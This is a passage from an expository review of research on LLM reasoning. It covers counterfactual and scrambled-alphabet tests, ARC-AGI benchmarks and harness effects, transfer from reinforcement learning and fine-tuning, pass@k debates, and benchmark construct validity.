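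Wu and colleagues admit that the changed tasks may be harder in themselves. Base 11, for instance, needs an extra digit. They also note that a solver can sometimes avoid the new rule by translating the problem into the familiar version. To add 36 and 47 in base 9, it could convert them to 33 and 43 in base 10, add those to get 76, and convert the result back to 84. This relies on ordinary addition, but it would be odd not to call it reasoning. Models that were better at the usual tasks also tended to be better at the changed ones, and the researchers conclude that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum.

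All four models in the study are obsolete, and there is little comparable evidence about reasoning models. Some newer studies use "counterfactual" in a different sense. For example, suppose a program adds a hidden number to its input, and it printed 8 when the input was 3. To say what it would have printed for an input of 5, the solver has to work out that the hidden number is 5 and then add it to get 10. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), o4-mini and QwQ-32B scored below 50% on programming questions of this general kind, though both were almost perfect when they only had to run a program with a changed input. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests six models on open-ended questions about the consequences of an imagined change to the world. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best but were still far from perfect.

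These results show weaknesses in inferring hidden facts and following long chains of consequences, but they don't measure how well a reasoning model follows a changed rule stated in the prompt. GPT-5 could keep a running total over about 2,000 additions, so it could probably do two-digit sums in base 9 with little trouble.

### Scrambled alphabets

In the 1980s, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised letter puzzles to study how people make analogies. For example, if *abcd* changes to *abce*, what does *ijkl* change to? Most people answer *ijkm*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. In 2023, the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 solved puzzles like this as accurately as people did.

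The ordinary alphabet appears throughout training data, so critics replaced it. Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested GPT-3 with shuffled alphabets and with larger steps between letters. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested several models on shuffled alphabets and on alphabets of symbols. The models did much worse on the variations, while people did about as well as they had with the ordinary alphabet.

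For example, a prompt might give the alphabet as *x f q m b t k w*, show *x f q m* changing to *x f q b*, and ask how *f q m b* changes by the same rule. The rule replaces the last letter with the next one in this alphabet, and *t* comes after *b*, so the answer is *f q m t*.

Webb and his colleagues replied that the scrambled problems test a different skill, because the solver has to convert each letter into its position in the list. They added that LLMs were known to be bad at counting. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the scrambled problems about as well as people.

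Lewis and Mitchell reject the claim about positions because a solver can find *b* in the example's list and read the next letter without knowing that *b* is fifth. They add that Hofstadter's puzzles were never supposed to depend on arithmetic, so a model that needs to count isn't solving them as intended.

The two sides disagree about which ability the models lacked, but they agree on the basic results. Beger and colleagues, whose group includes Mitchell, report GPT-3's human-level score on the ordinary problems without disputing it. Webb's counting explanation assumes that the models failed the scrambled problems when they worked without code.

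The code is good evidence for Webb's side that GPT-4 could find the abstract pattern and then fail to apply it. To write a program that moves the last letter along by one, GPT-4 had to work out that this was the rule, and the computer only looked up the letter. Similarly, models with a correct method for the Tower of Hanoi could still make wrong moves.

Counting is a less convincing explanation of why it failed. Attention heads are well suited to finding an earlier occurrence of a letter and copying what follows it, at least when the step is a single place. Larger steps do require something like counting. Adding a list of neighbours to the prompt ("after *b* comes *t*") and checking whether accuracy recovers could easily settle this.

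Lewis and Mitchell are still right that the models' skill was fragile. They cite a comparison with adults and children in which LLMs again did poorly on the variations. People who can solve these puzzles in one alphabet can usually solve them in another without a computer, but in 2024 the leading LLMs could not do so reliably.

### ARC and its shortcuts

The letter puzzles always use some ordered list. François Chollet, an AI researcher, wanted a test in which every problem had its own rule. In 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Its puzzles show coloured grids before and after a transformation, as in ConceptARC. Solving them requires only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and remembering one puzzle should help little with the next.

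Ordinary LLMs did badly on ARC puzzles. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) found GPT-4 far behind people even on ConceptARC, which is simpler. In a 2024 competition, the best program solved about 54% of a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. A preview version of o3 then scored 76% on a different private set with little reasoning effort and 88% with a lot. People had averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, came out in March 2025, and its puzzles take people about five minutes each instead of 30 seconds.

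Beger and colleagues found that, on ConceptARC, models reach correct grids by unintended rules more often than people do. Such rules can fit every example in a puzzle and then fail on the next grid. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to output the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the colours that appeared least often, sort them by code number and take the second. Both rules give 2 for a row with the codes 1, 2, 3, but for 2, 1, 3 the intended rule gives 1 and Claude's still gives 2.

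The stated rule matched the model's output grid in over 90% of the cases the researchers examined. The model plausibly used that rule to solve the puzzle, but it could also have produced the grid some other way and then generated a rule to fit it.

It is therefore useful that they also changed the puzzles themselves. The researchers replaced the digits that stand for colours with symbols, so that 0 became an exclamation mark and 1 a question mark, and tested GPT-5.2 twice on each version:

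| Puzzles | With digits | With symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

The puzzles' rules were the same, so part of GPT-5.2's score depended on the digits. The model may have used their numerical order, or it may have been familiar with ARC puzzles in that format. A change of prompt format can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to shortcuts, so shuffling the colour codes would be a better test for shortcuts. On ARC-AGI-1, the model kept about four-fifths of its accuracy, so the encoding does not explain most of its success.

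### Using a rule in more than one way

Someone who understands the rule behind a grid puzzle should be able to do more than produce the output grid. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) tested five models on 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with five additional tasks: writing a program for the rule, identifying which of five examples followed it, creating an example, repairing a broken one, and working backwards from an output to a possible input.

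The models solved 63–89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way but passed all five further tests on 21–58%. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

These drops are less serious than they look, because a model with an 85% chance of passing each test would pass all five only 44% of the time if the results were independent. The researchers acknowledge this and found that passes tended to cluster on the same puzzles. They also ran most of the models with little reasoning effort, and no group of people took all five tests for comparison.

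They also report cases in which a model wrote a correct program but failed another test, which shows that a model can state a rule correctly in one setting and break it in another. The model's answer agreed with its own program in only 21% of these cases, but a low figure was to be expected because a wrong answer will nearly always disagree with a correct program.

The extra tests changed the ranking, which is the strongest argument for using them. MiniMax M2.5 beat Kimi K2.5 on ordinary puzzles by 72.9% to 63.4%, but Kimi passed all five extra tests nearly twice as often, by 38.6% to 20.6%. Some of the failures, though, are due to models answering inconsistently. On 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed completely, running the five different tests again exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, compared with 20.2% for running a single test five times.

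*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested models' consistency on 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best open model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the grids. It got at least one grid right in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%.

If the model had an independent 63.5% chance of getting each grid right, it would get all ten right in about 1% of the puzzles. So it had a reliable rule for a good number of the puzzles. For many others, it either had a rule that worked only on some grids or made mistakes when applying a good one.

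The researchers also compared the model's internal activations for different puzzles. Puzzles that needed the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, usually had more similar activations than puzzles that needed different operations. This held in 73.4% of comparisons in one of the middle layers (chance would give 50%), and in 71.6% of comparisons between puzzles that looked similar. The model therefore seems to represent the operation separately from the puzzle's appearance. Nobody has yet changed these activations to see whether the model's answers change, so the model may not be using them.

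### Games without instructions

In all these puzzles, the solver knows that it has to find a rule and apply it. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, doesn't provide even this information. It consists of simple games on a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told what the controls do or how to win.

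To keep the games in *ARC-AGI-3* unfamiliar, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) used no words, numbers or recognisable pictures and avoided copying existing games. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player has learned. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people can solve each one, and a typical person may well fail several.

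The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap that limits the reward for being faster than the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. Thinking is free, because only moves in the game count as actions.

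In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.40% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.20% |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.10% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had solved large planning problems about as well as the best classical planners. But in those problems the model was given every action and the goal, and here it had to discover them.

A low score could also come from the harness, the software that decides what the model sees and remembers. A team at Duke University built a harness that let Opus 4.6 run code to search its record of earlier moves. The model's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in one game but stayed at 0% in another. With the right support, then, the model could read the grids and choose good moves, at least in the first game. The foundation saw this as a reason to keep such harnesses out of its official scores, since the software can include people's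 ideas about the games.

### What the harness remembers

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing long conversations. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the results for each level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
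|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes for itself. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses the conversation when it gets too long. Both use the same model and games.

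Memory therefore seems to explain most of the gap. If Astra had been unable to work out the rules of a third of the games, better record-keeping alone would hardly have brought it to nearly 100%. Extra effort raised the score a lot with the standard harness and barely at all with the provider's. One would expect this if the model had been using the extra effort to rediscover things it had already worked out. ARC Prize also found that, where both harnesses led to a solution, the provider's used 49% fewer tokens.

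In the bottom row of the table, reasoning effort was set to none, so there should have been little or no hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. The improvement probably came mostly from keeping a fuller record of what had happened in the game. Researchers could check this by giving the model a complete log of screens and moves but none of its earlier reasoning.

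Memory and reasoning are hard to separate completely, because a player who can keep only notes has to decide what to write down before knowing which details matter. Astra did this well, using a shorthand it invented, in which "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" was part of a plan for moving coloured mechanisms. But people don't need notes to remember what they did a minute ago, so the provider's harness allows a fairer comparison with them. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

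The harness probably lowered the models' scores in March too, but it can't explain all of the improvement since then. Even with only its own notes, Astra scored more than 100 times as high as Opus 4.6 had.

At maximum effort with the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed the level, so it leaves out those who got stuck. Once frontier models understand a game, they play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded, and says this turned out to be wrong for frontier models.

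The comparison favours Astra in one respect, because the testers received $5 for each game they solved and nothing for saving moves. Trying a key is often quicker for a person than thinking about it, while Astra could think at length before every move. The result shows that Astra learns a game's rules from very little experience, but its 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt.

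### How new the games were to Astra

The official scores come from 55 games that the foundation doesn't publish. Their mechanics overlap little with those of the 25 public practice games, so Astra can't have reached 99.9% by memorising solutions to the public ones.

It may still have had a lot of relevant practice. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Gemini 3 wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta. These are the standard ARC colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The foundation concludes that ARC data was well represented in the model's training, and suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A developer could likewise train a model on many similar games. The public set had been available for about six months when Astra's results came out, and outsiders don't know what OpenAI used for training.

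Such practice would make the kind of task familiar, but Astra would still have had to discover each game's rules, since a player that knows only what such games are generally like doesn't know what a particular key does. The result would then be better evidence that Astra can learn new rules in a familiar kind of game than that it can cope with a wholly unfamiliar task. Testing it on games that nobody had published before its training ended, in a different format such as text or sound instead of a grid, could help show whether it can do both.

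The games are also much tidier than most situations in which people have to learn something new. ARC Prize itself says they lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. The same action in the same state always has the same result, nothing happens between turns, and every level has a definite way to win. A player can therefore test a guess about the rules with one or two moves and trust the outcome. Someone learning how a company works, or why a machine sometimes fails, gets noisier evidence and may never find out whether their explanation was right.

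## Whether training on one kind of reasoning improves others

OpenAI may have trained Astra on many games like those in ARC-AGI-3. Outsiders can't test whether such practice would help Astra with very different tasks, but they can run similar tests on open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They train a model on one kind of task and measure transfer, the resulting change in its performance on another kind.

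### How far a skill can reach

Suppose a model has practised Knights and Knaves puzzles with up to five people. What it learned might help with:

- new puzzles of the same size
- longer problems, such as puzzles with eight people
- new combinations of skills it already has, such as a puzzle in which some of the clues are sums
- other domains, such as algebra or programming

Training can make a model better at new problems of the kind it practised without making it much better at related tests. Ye and colleagues' small model could solve most word problems longer than those it had practised. Olmo 3 got better at new MuSR problems, but its accuracy on related tests mostly stayed the same.

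### Imitation and trial and error

There are two common ways to train a skill. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model worked solutions, often from a stronger model, and adjust its parameters to make each token of the solution more likely. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the model's own correct attempts. A common method compares several attempts at the same problem and gives attempt $i$ the score

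$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $R_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{R}$ is the average for the group and $\sigma_R$ is its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less so. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning of this kind can only build on what the model already gets right occasionally, while supervised fine-tuning can train it on solutions it would never have found.

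Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, can harm other skills more than reinforcement learning does. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with each method. Supervised fine-tuning raised its score on AIME 2024 from 14.3% to 63.0%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 33.1%. But supervised fine-tuning lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 66.2% to 22.0%, while reinforcement learning lowered it only to 59.6%.

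On HaluEval, which consists of yes-or-no questions, the model's score fell from 35.8% to exactly 0% after supervised fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model had probably stopped giving answers in the required form, since a model that had only become worse at judging the questions would still get some right by guessing.

### Mathematics, code, knowledge and puzzles

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, compared 18 open models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points on the kinds of task they had trained on and lost 3.19 points on other kinds. Results varied widely between models. One coding model gained 30 points on the kinds of task it had trained on and lost 23 on other kinds, while another improved on both, by about 25 and 24 points.

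Models trained on mathematics, code or both improved by an average of 11.08 points in mathematics and 5.82 in code, but lost 0.27 points on tasks in law, finance, medicine and fact-checking, which depend more on knowledge.

The 18 models differed in much more than their training domains, so Hu and colleagues also trained three copies of one 1.5-billion-parameter model, each on 40,000 problems from a single domain. The copy trained on mathematics improved at mathematics and code but got worse at the knowledge-heavy tasks. The copy trained on knowledge-heavy questions improved at mathematics but, surprisingly, also got worse at the knowledge-heavy tasks. The researchers' explanation is that legal and medical questions share no common pattern of reasoning, while mathematics and code do. A model this small may also lack the necessary facts, which practice at reasoning won't supply.

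They describe the weak transfer as consistent across base models because the gap between gains inside and outside the training domain stayed at about five points. But when they trained Llama-3.2-3B on mathematics, it improved by 6.47 points in mathematics and 1.41 points in other domains. This was still some transfer, whereas the 1.5-billion-parameter model's scores had fallen outside its training domain.

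Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time and tested them across six domains. Performance on mathematics, code and science improved even when the training problems came from other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program does improved mainly with training on the same kind of problem. The researchers think Qwen's earlier training data already included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any further training could bring out those skills, whereas the model had to learn the others.

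Other studies don't fit this division neatly. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on algorithmic tasks, and its algebra score rose from 23.8% to 52.9% and its geometry score from 0.8% to 23.2%. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that training Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics made it better at logic puzzles, and vice versa. But training on mathematics usually made it worse at code, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues had found. Training it on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number with arithmetic, lowered its score on one coding test from 70.1% to 23.8%.

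Some of these changes probably have little to do with reasoning. In Li and colleagues' study, training on code raised the base Qwen2.5-7B model's score on Zebra logic puzzles from 0.27% to 31.24%. But the version that could already follow instructions barely improved with the same training, from 31.50% to 32.14%. The base model most likely improved because it learned to give its answers in a form that the scoring software could read.

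Li and colleagues also tested a model with different templates, meaning the fixed text that surrounds each question. After training on Knights and Knaves, it scored 73.2% on MATH-500 with the template from its training and 1.8% with another. A comparison between domains can therefore be very misleading if one of the tests uses an unfamiliar template. Counting unreadable answers separately would help here too.

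### The order of training

In *When Domains Interact* (February 2026), Yang, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when a model is trained on one domain and then another. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and 5,000 problems from each of four domains: mathematics, science, Knights and Knaves, and a mixed set of puzzles.

Training on Knights and Knaves improved the model's mathematics much more than training on mathematics improved its performance on Knights and Knaves. Training on Knights and Knaves raised its score on MATH-500 from 36.4% to 60.6%, almost as much as training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics raised its score on Knights and Knaves from 21.3% to only 30.3%, compared with 97.7% after training on Knights and Knaves itself.

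Format may explain part of this too. On GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, the model initially scored about 10%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Training on mathematics raised its score to 19.6%, still worse than guessing.

When the researchers trained the model on two domains in turn, the order made a large difference:

| Training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
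| Mathematics, then science | 83.3% | 40.8% |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8% | 25.4% |

A model trained only on science scored 38.3% in science. Later training on mathematics undid much of what it had learned, but later training on logic or puzzles undid little, so further training in general isn't the cause. Training on logic, then mathematics, then science gave an average score of 70.0%, while training on science, then mathematics, then logic gave 56.3%. Mixing all three from the start gave 71.9%.

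Yang and colleagues don't know why the order matters, and they tested only one small model. Their scores are hard to compare across experiments because accuracy after training on mathematics alone is 66.3% in one set of results and 82.8% in another.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

All these studies measure whether a model gets better. They leave open whether reinforcement learning gives it new abilities or only makes it use old ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to find out by giving models many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

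$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves each problem 2% of the time before reinforcement learning. After training, it solves one of them 90% of the time and never solves the other.

| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 45% |
| 16 | 28% | 50% |
| 64 | 73% | 50% |
| 1,024 | nearly 100% | 50% |

The trained model is far more useful to someone who asks once, but after training it can no longer solve one of the two problems the base model could solve.

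Yue and colleagues found this crossing of the curves in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, across mathematics, code and questions about images. With 128 attempts, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems in one mathematics test than its trained version. To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest problems. For 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K, the base model had written at least one valid chain. They concluded that reinforcement learning, as developers then practised it, makes a model more efficient but doesn't take it beyond what its base model can do. Supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new ways of reasoning.

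This fits the way the training works, since a problem that the model never solves provides no reward to learn from. But the meaning of "already in the base model" depends on how improbable the solution is. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It would solve the problem about once in ten billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raised the chance for each step to 90%, the model would solve the long one about 35% of the time. Calling that a mere gain in efficiency would be misleading. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce any solution, so they limited their tests to practical numbers of attempts.

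Pass@k also depends on how varied a model's answers are. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that choosing tokens more randomly partly restored the trained models' scores at large k, so part of the apparent loss came from repetitive sampling. Their own results varied by task and model size. On AIME 2024, their trained 7-billion-parameter model fell behind its base model at 64 attempts, while the 32-billion-parameter one stayed ahead of its base throughout. On Zebra puzzles, both trained models solved problems that their base models couldn't within the attempts allowed.

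Another possible reason for the crossing is that the training was too short. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that much longer reinforcement learning uncovered strategies that base models didn't reach even with extensive sampling. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that the gains from this approach shrank after thousands of steps and that performance sometimes declined. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 in Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Much of the improvement may come from the teacher's guidance, though, so the result is compatible with Yue and colleagues'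 view that models can get new reasoning from outside.

### Combining old skills

A model could also gain an ability by combining skills it already has. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025) tested this with invented operations on strings of text. The model first learned the operations one at a time. Reinforcement learning on pairs of operations then gave it a new ability to chain them, which extended to pairs it had never practised and to longer chains. Supervised training on the same data didn't have this effect.

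*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The researchers trained small transformers from scratch to transform strings and write out the steps. One operation shifted each letter along the alphabet, and another moved letters to new positions in the string. Shifting CAT by one letter gives DBU, and then moving the last letter to the front gives UDB. The models did almost perfectly on combinations of operations they had practised but failed almost completely on new ones. They also did badly on strings of a different length. A little training on the new cases quickly fixed the problem, but the researchers saw this as a patch rather than real generalisation.

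These models were trained only on the exercises, though, and Li and Webb's small networks developed abstract roles more reliably when their training rules were more varied. The failures in the mirage experiment may therefore come from a lack of variety in the training examples. Ye and colleagues' model, which was also small, did generalise to longer problems. The mirage experiment is good evidence that a model can write fluent steps without having a general method, but poor evidence about large models, which have learned from an enormous variety of texts. Its results also conflict with Gemini 3.1 Pro's success on new planning problems written in random strings.

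### Training as a choice among strategies

Cheng, Huang and colleagues, whose study came out in October 2026, tried to explain why the evidence on transfer and pass@k points in so many directions. They gave Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT the same reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but elsewhere they often moved in opposite directions:

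| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3% | 33.1% | 25.9% | 28.4% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0% | 23.6% | 24.4% | 21.0% |
| GPQA (science) | 42.4% | 47.3% | 38.1% | 35.9% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3% | 66.1% | 69.3% | 65.0% |
| ToolUse (calling software) | 30.9% | 22.7% | 43.3% | 52.6% |

Some of this may be because Gemma had already been trained to follow instructions and Qwen hadn't. On one ToolUse question, Qwen made the correct call both before and after the training, but afterwards it also invented a reply and repeated the call, which made the answer wrong.

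Pass@1024 went both ways too. It fell in some tests, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but rose in BoxNet, where the model has to plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets:

| Test and model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@1024 before | Pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoxNet, Qwen | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |
| BoxNet, Gemma | 9.1% | 7.3% | 16.0% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2024, Qwen | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
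| AIME 2025, Qwen | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

The AIME changes are weak evidence. Qwen's drop on AIME 2024 comes from two questions. The base model had answered one correctly three times in 1,024 attempts and the other only once. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a question right about once in 1,024 attempts.

The BoxNet results are more convincing because a model is unlikely to guess a whole plan correctly. After training, Gemma solved one BoxNet problem in 749 of 1,024 attempts, up from none. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training raised its BoxNet pass@1024 further, to 67.0%. However, the model trained on this mixture never solved one programming problem that the base model had solved 375 times, because all the programs it wrote were too slow.

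To see what had changed, the researchers compared Qwen's solutions before and after training on mathematics. Both versions answered each of 240 questions 16 times, and another LLM grouped the answers by strategy. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, while the trained model used only one of them in all 16 answers.

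Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that didn't appear among the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new, because a strategy the base model uses 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time. A second batch of 16 answers from the base model would show how many "new" strategies turn up by chance.

The researchers propose that a model in effect chooses a strategy $z$ for a problem $x$ and then carries it out to reach an answer $y$:

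$$P(z, y \mid x) = P(z \mid x)\, P(y \mid x, z)$$

Reinforcement learning on mathematics makes the strategies that work in mathematics more likely, and this preference spreads to other problems that the model represents in a similar way. In an idealised version of their theory, the model ends up choosing only among the strategies that training favours, in the same proportions as before. If it carries out every strategy perfectly, its chance of solving a new problem becomes

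$$\frac{P_{\text{base}}(\text{favoured and valid})}{P_{\text{base}}(\text{favoured})}$$

where a valid strategy is one that works for the new problem. Suppose the base model uses algebra 50% of the time, lists all the cases 30% of the time and draws a diagram 20% of the time, and training favours algebra and listing cases. For a problem that only listing solves, the chance of success rises from 30% to 30/80, or 37.5%. For a problem that needs a diagram, it falls from 20% to zero.

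This theory explains how the same training can cause both gains and losses. It also explains how pass@1024 can rise without any new strategy, if training makes a very rare strategy common enough to appear in 1,024 attempts. But the theory assumes that the set of strategies is fixed from the start, so it can't be used to show that training never adds one. It could also be made to fit almost any pattern of transfer after the fact, because the researchers didn't measure which strategies each test needs. A stronger test would be to record a base model's strategies on several new kinds of problem, predict which scores will fall after training on mathematics, and then train the model and check the predictions.

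Even if training only makes a model more likely to use methods it already has, it may still improve the model's reasoning, because choosing a suitable method is a large part of solving a hard problem. Similarly, a student who learns when to use a method they already know has become better at reasoning.

### Models trained on many domains at once

These experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters and fairly short training on a few kinds of problem. The evidence on whether size helps is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that larger models gained more inside their training domain than outside it, while Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that their larger model stayed ahead of the base model it was trained from on AIME, no matter how many attempts the two were given.

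Frontier developers probably train on many domains together, and they don't publish the full list. In the studies that compared mixtures with single domains, mixing did about as well or better on average, though it lowered the puzzle score of Li and colleagues' model. A frontier model could therefore be good at mathematics, law and planning because it practised all of them, with hardly any transfer between them, or it could have learned something general from the variety, and its test scores would look much the same in both cases.

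Only a developer could properly test whether a model's skill at planning depends on practising planning problems during reinforcement learning. It could train two copies of a large model in the same way, except for leaving every planning problem out of one copy's reinforcement learning, and then compare both on planning. Both copies' original training data would still include text about planning, so the test would measure only what the later practice adds. If the two copies did equally well, the skill wouldn't depend on that practice.

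## Whether success on one kind of task predicts success on another

A model's score on one kind of task can predict its score on another even without any transfer between them, as long as models that score high on one also score high on the other, for whatever reason.

If a company trains each new model on more mathematics and programming than the last, for example, scores in both subjects will rise together. A prediction based on this pattern fails if the company leaves programming out of the training, and it is no use for subjects the company didn't train for.

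Something similar may explain part of the recent progress in AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately worked on both subjects, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because programs can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

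### What a test measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a test score is evidence about what the test is supposed to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which, like reasoning, cannot be measured directly the way height can.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced LLM benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. About a fifth of the benchmarks were meant to test reasoning. Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% of the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

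A test can be valid even if its designers never argued that it was, so these figures reflect how people justify benchmarks more than how good the benchmarks are. Pairs of reviewers who read the same article also agreed only moderately. But the review does show how a narrow result can turn into a broad claim, using GSM8K, a set of math word problems, as an example. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics. They are less comfortable when people interpret its scores as evidence of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading and arithmetic, and nobody has measured how much each contributes.

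### Why the same score means less for a model

AIME, a mathematics competition, doesn't allow calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a high AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how well an LLM handles larger numbers. It would predict this for a teenager, because anyone who qualifies for AIME learned long multiplication years earlier and could multiply 4,817 by 3,906 on paper.

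Inferring untested skills from an exam score relies on how people learn. They learn skills in roughly the same order, and nobody has time to practise a million competition problems without picking up much else. Exam designers can leave out basic skills because nearly everyone who passes has them. A model may have been trained on a million such problems, so its score is much weaker evidence of the basic skills the exam leaves out than of the skills it tests.

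*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts were grouped into families of four similar ones. The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of single prompts correctly, but on average they got all four prompts in a family right 85.8% of the time.

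Most of that drop comes from requiring all four answers to be right. A model with an independent 97% chance on each prompt would get all four right 89% of the time. The top models do occasionally fail at things a child can do, but 73% of all the models' wrong answers were failures of visual perception. The researchers also favoured prompts on which a failure would be surprising, so the error rates don't describe easy tasks in general.

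### A common factor in test scores

If one general ability lay behind many different scores, a few tests would be enough to predict the rest. The simplest statistical version of this idea is the latent factor model, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies to benchmarks. In its usual form with one factor, it is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j f_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

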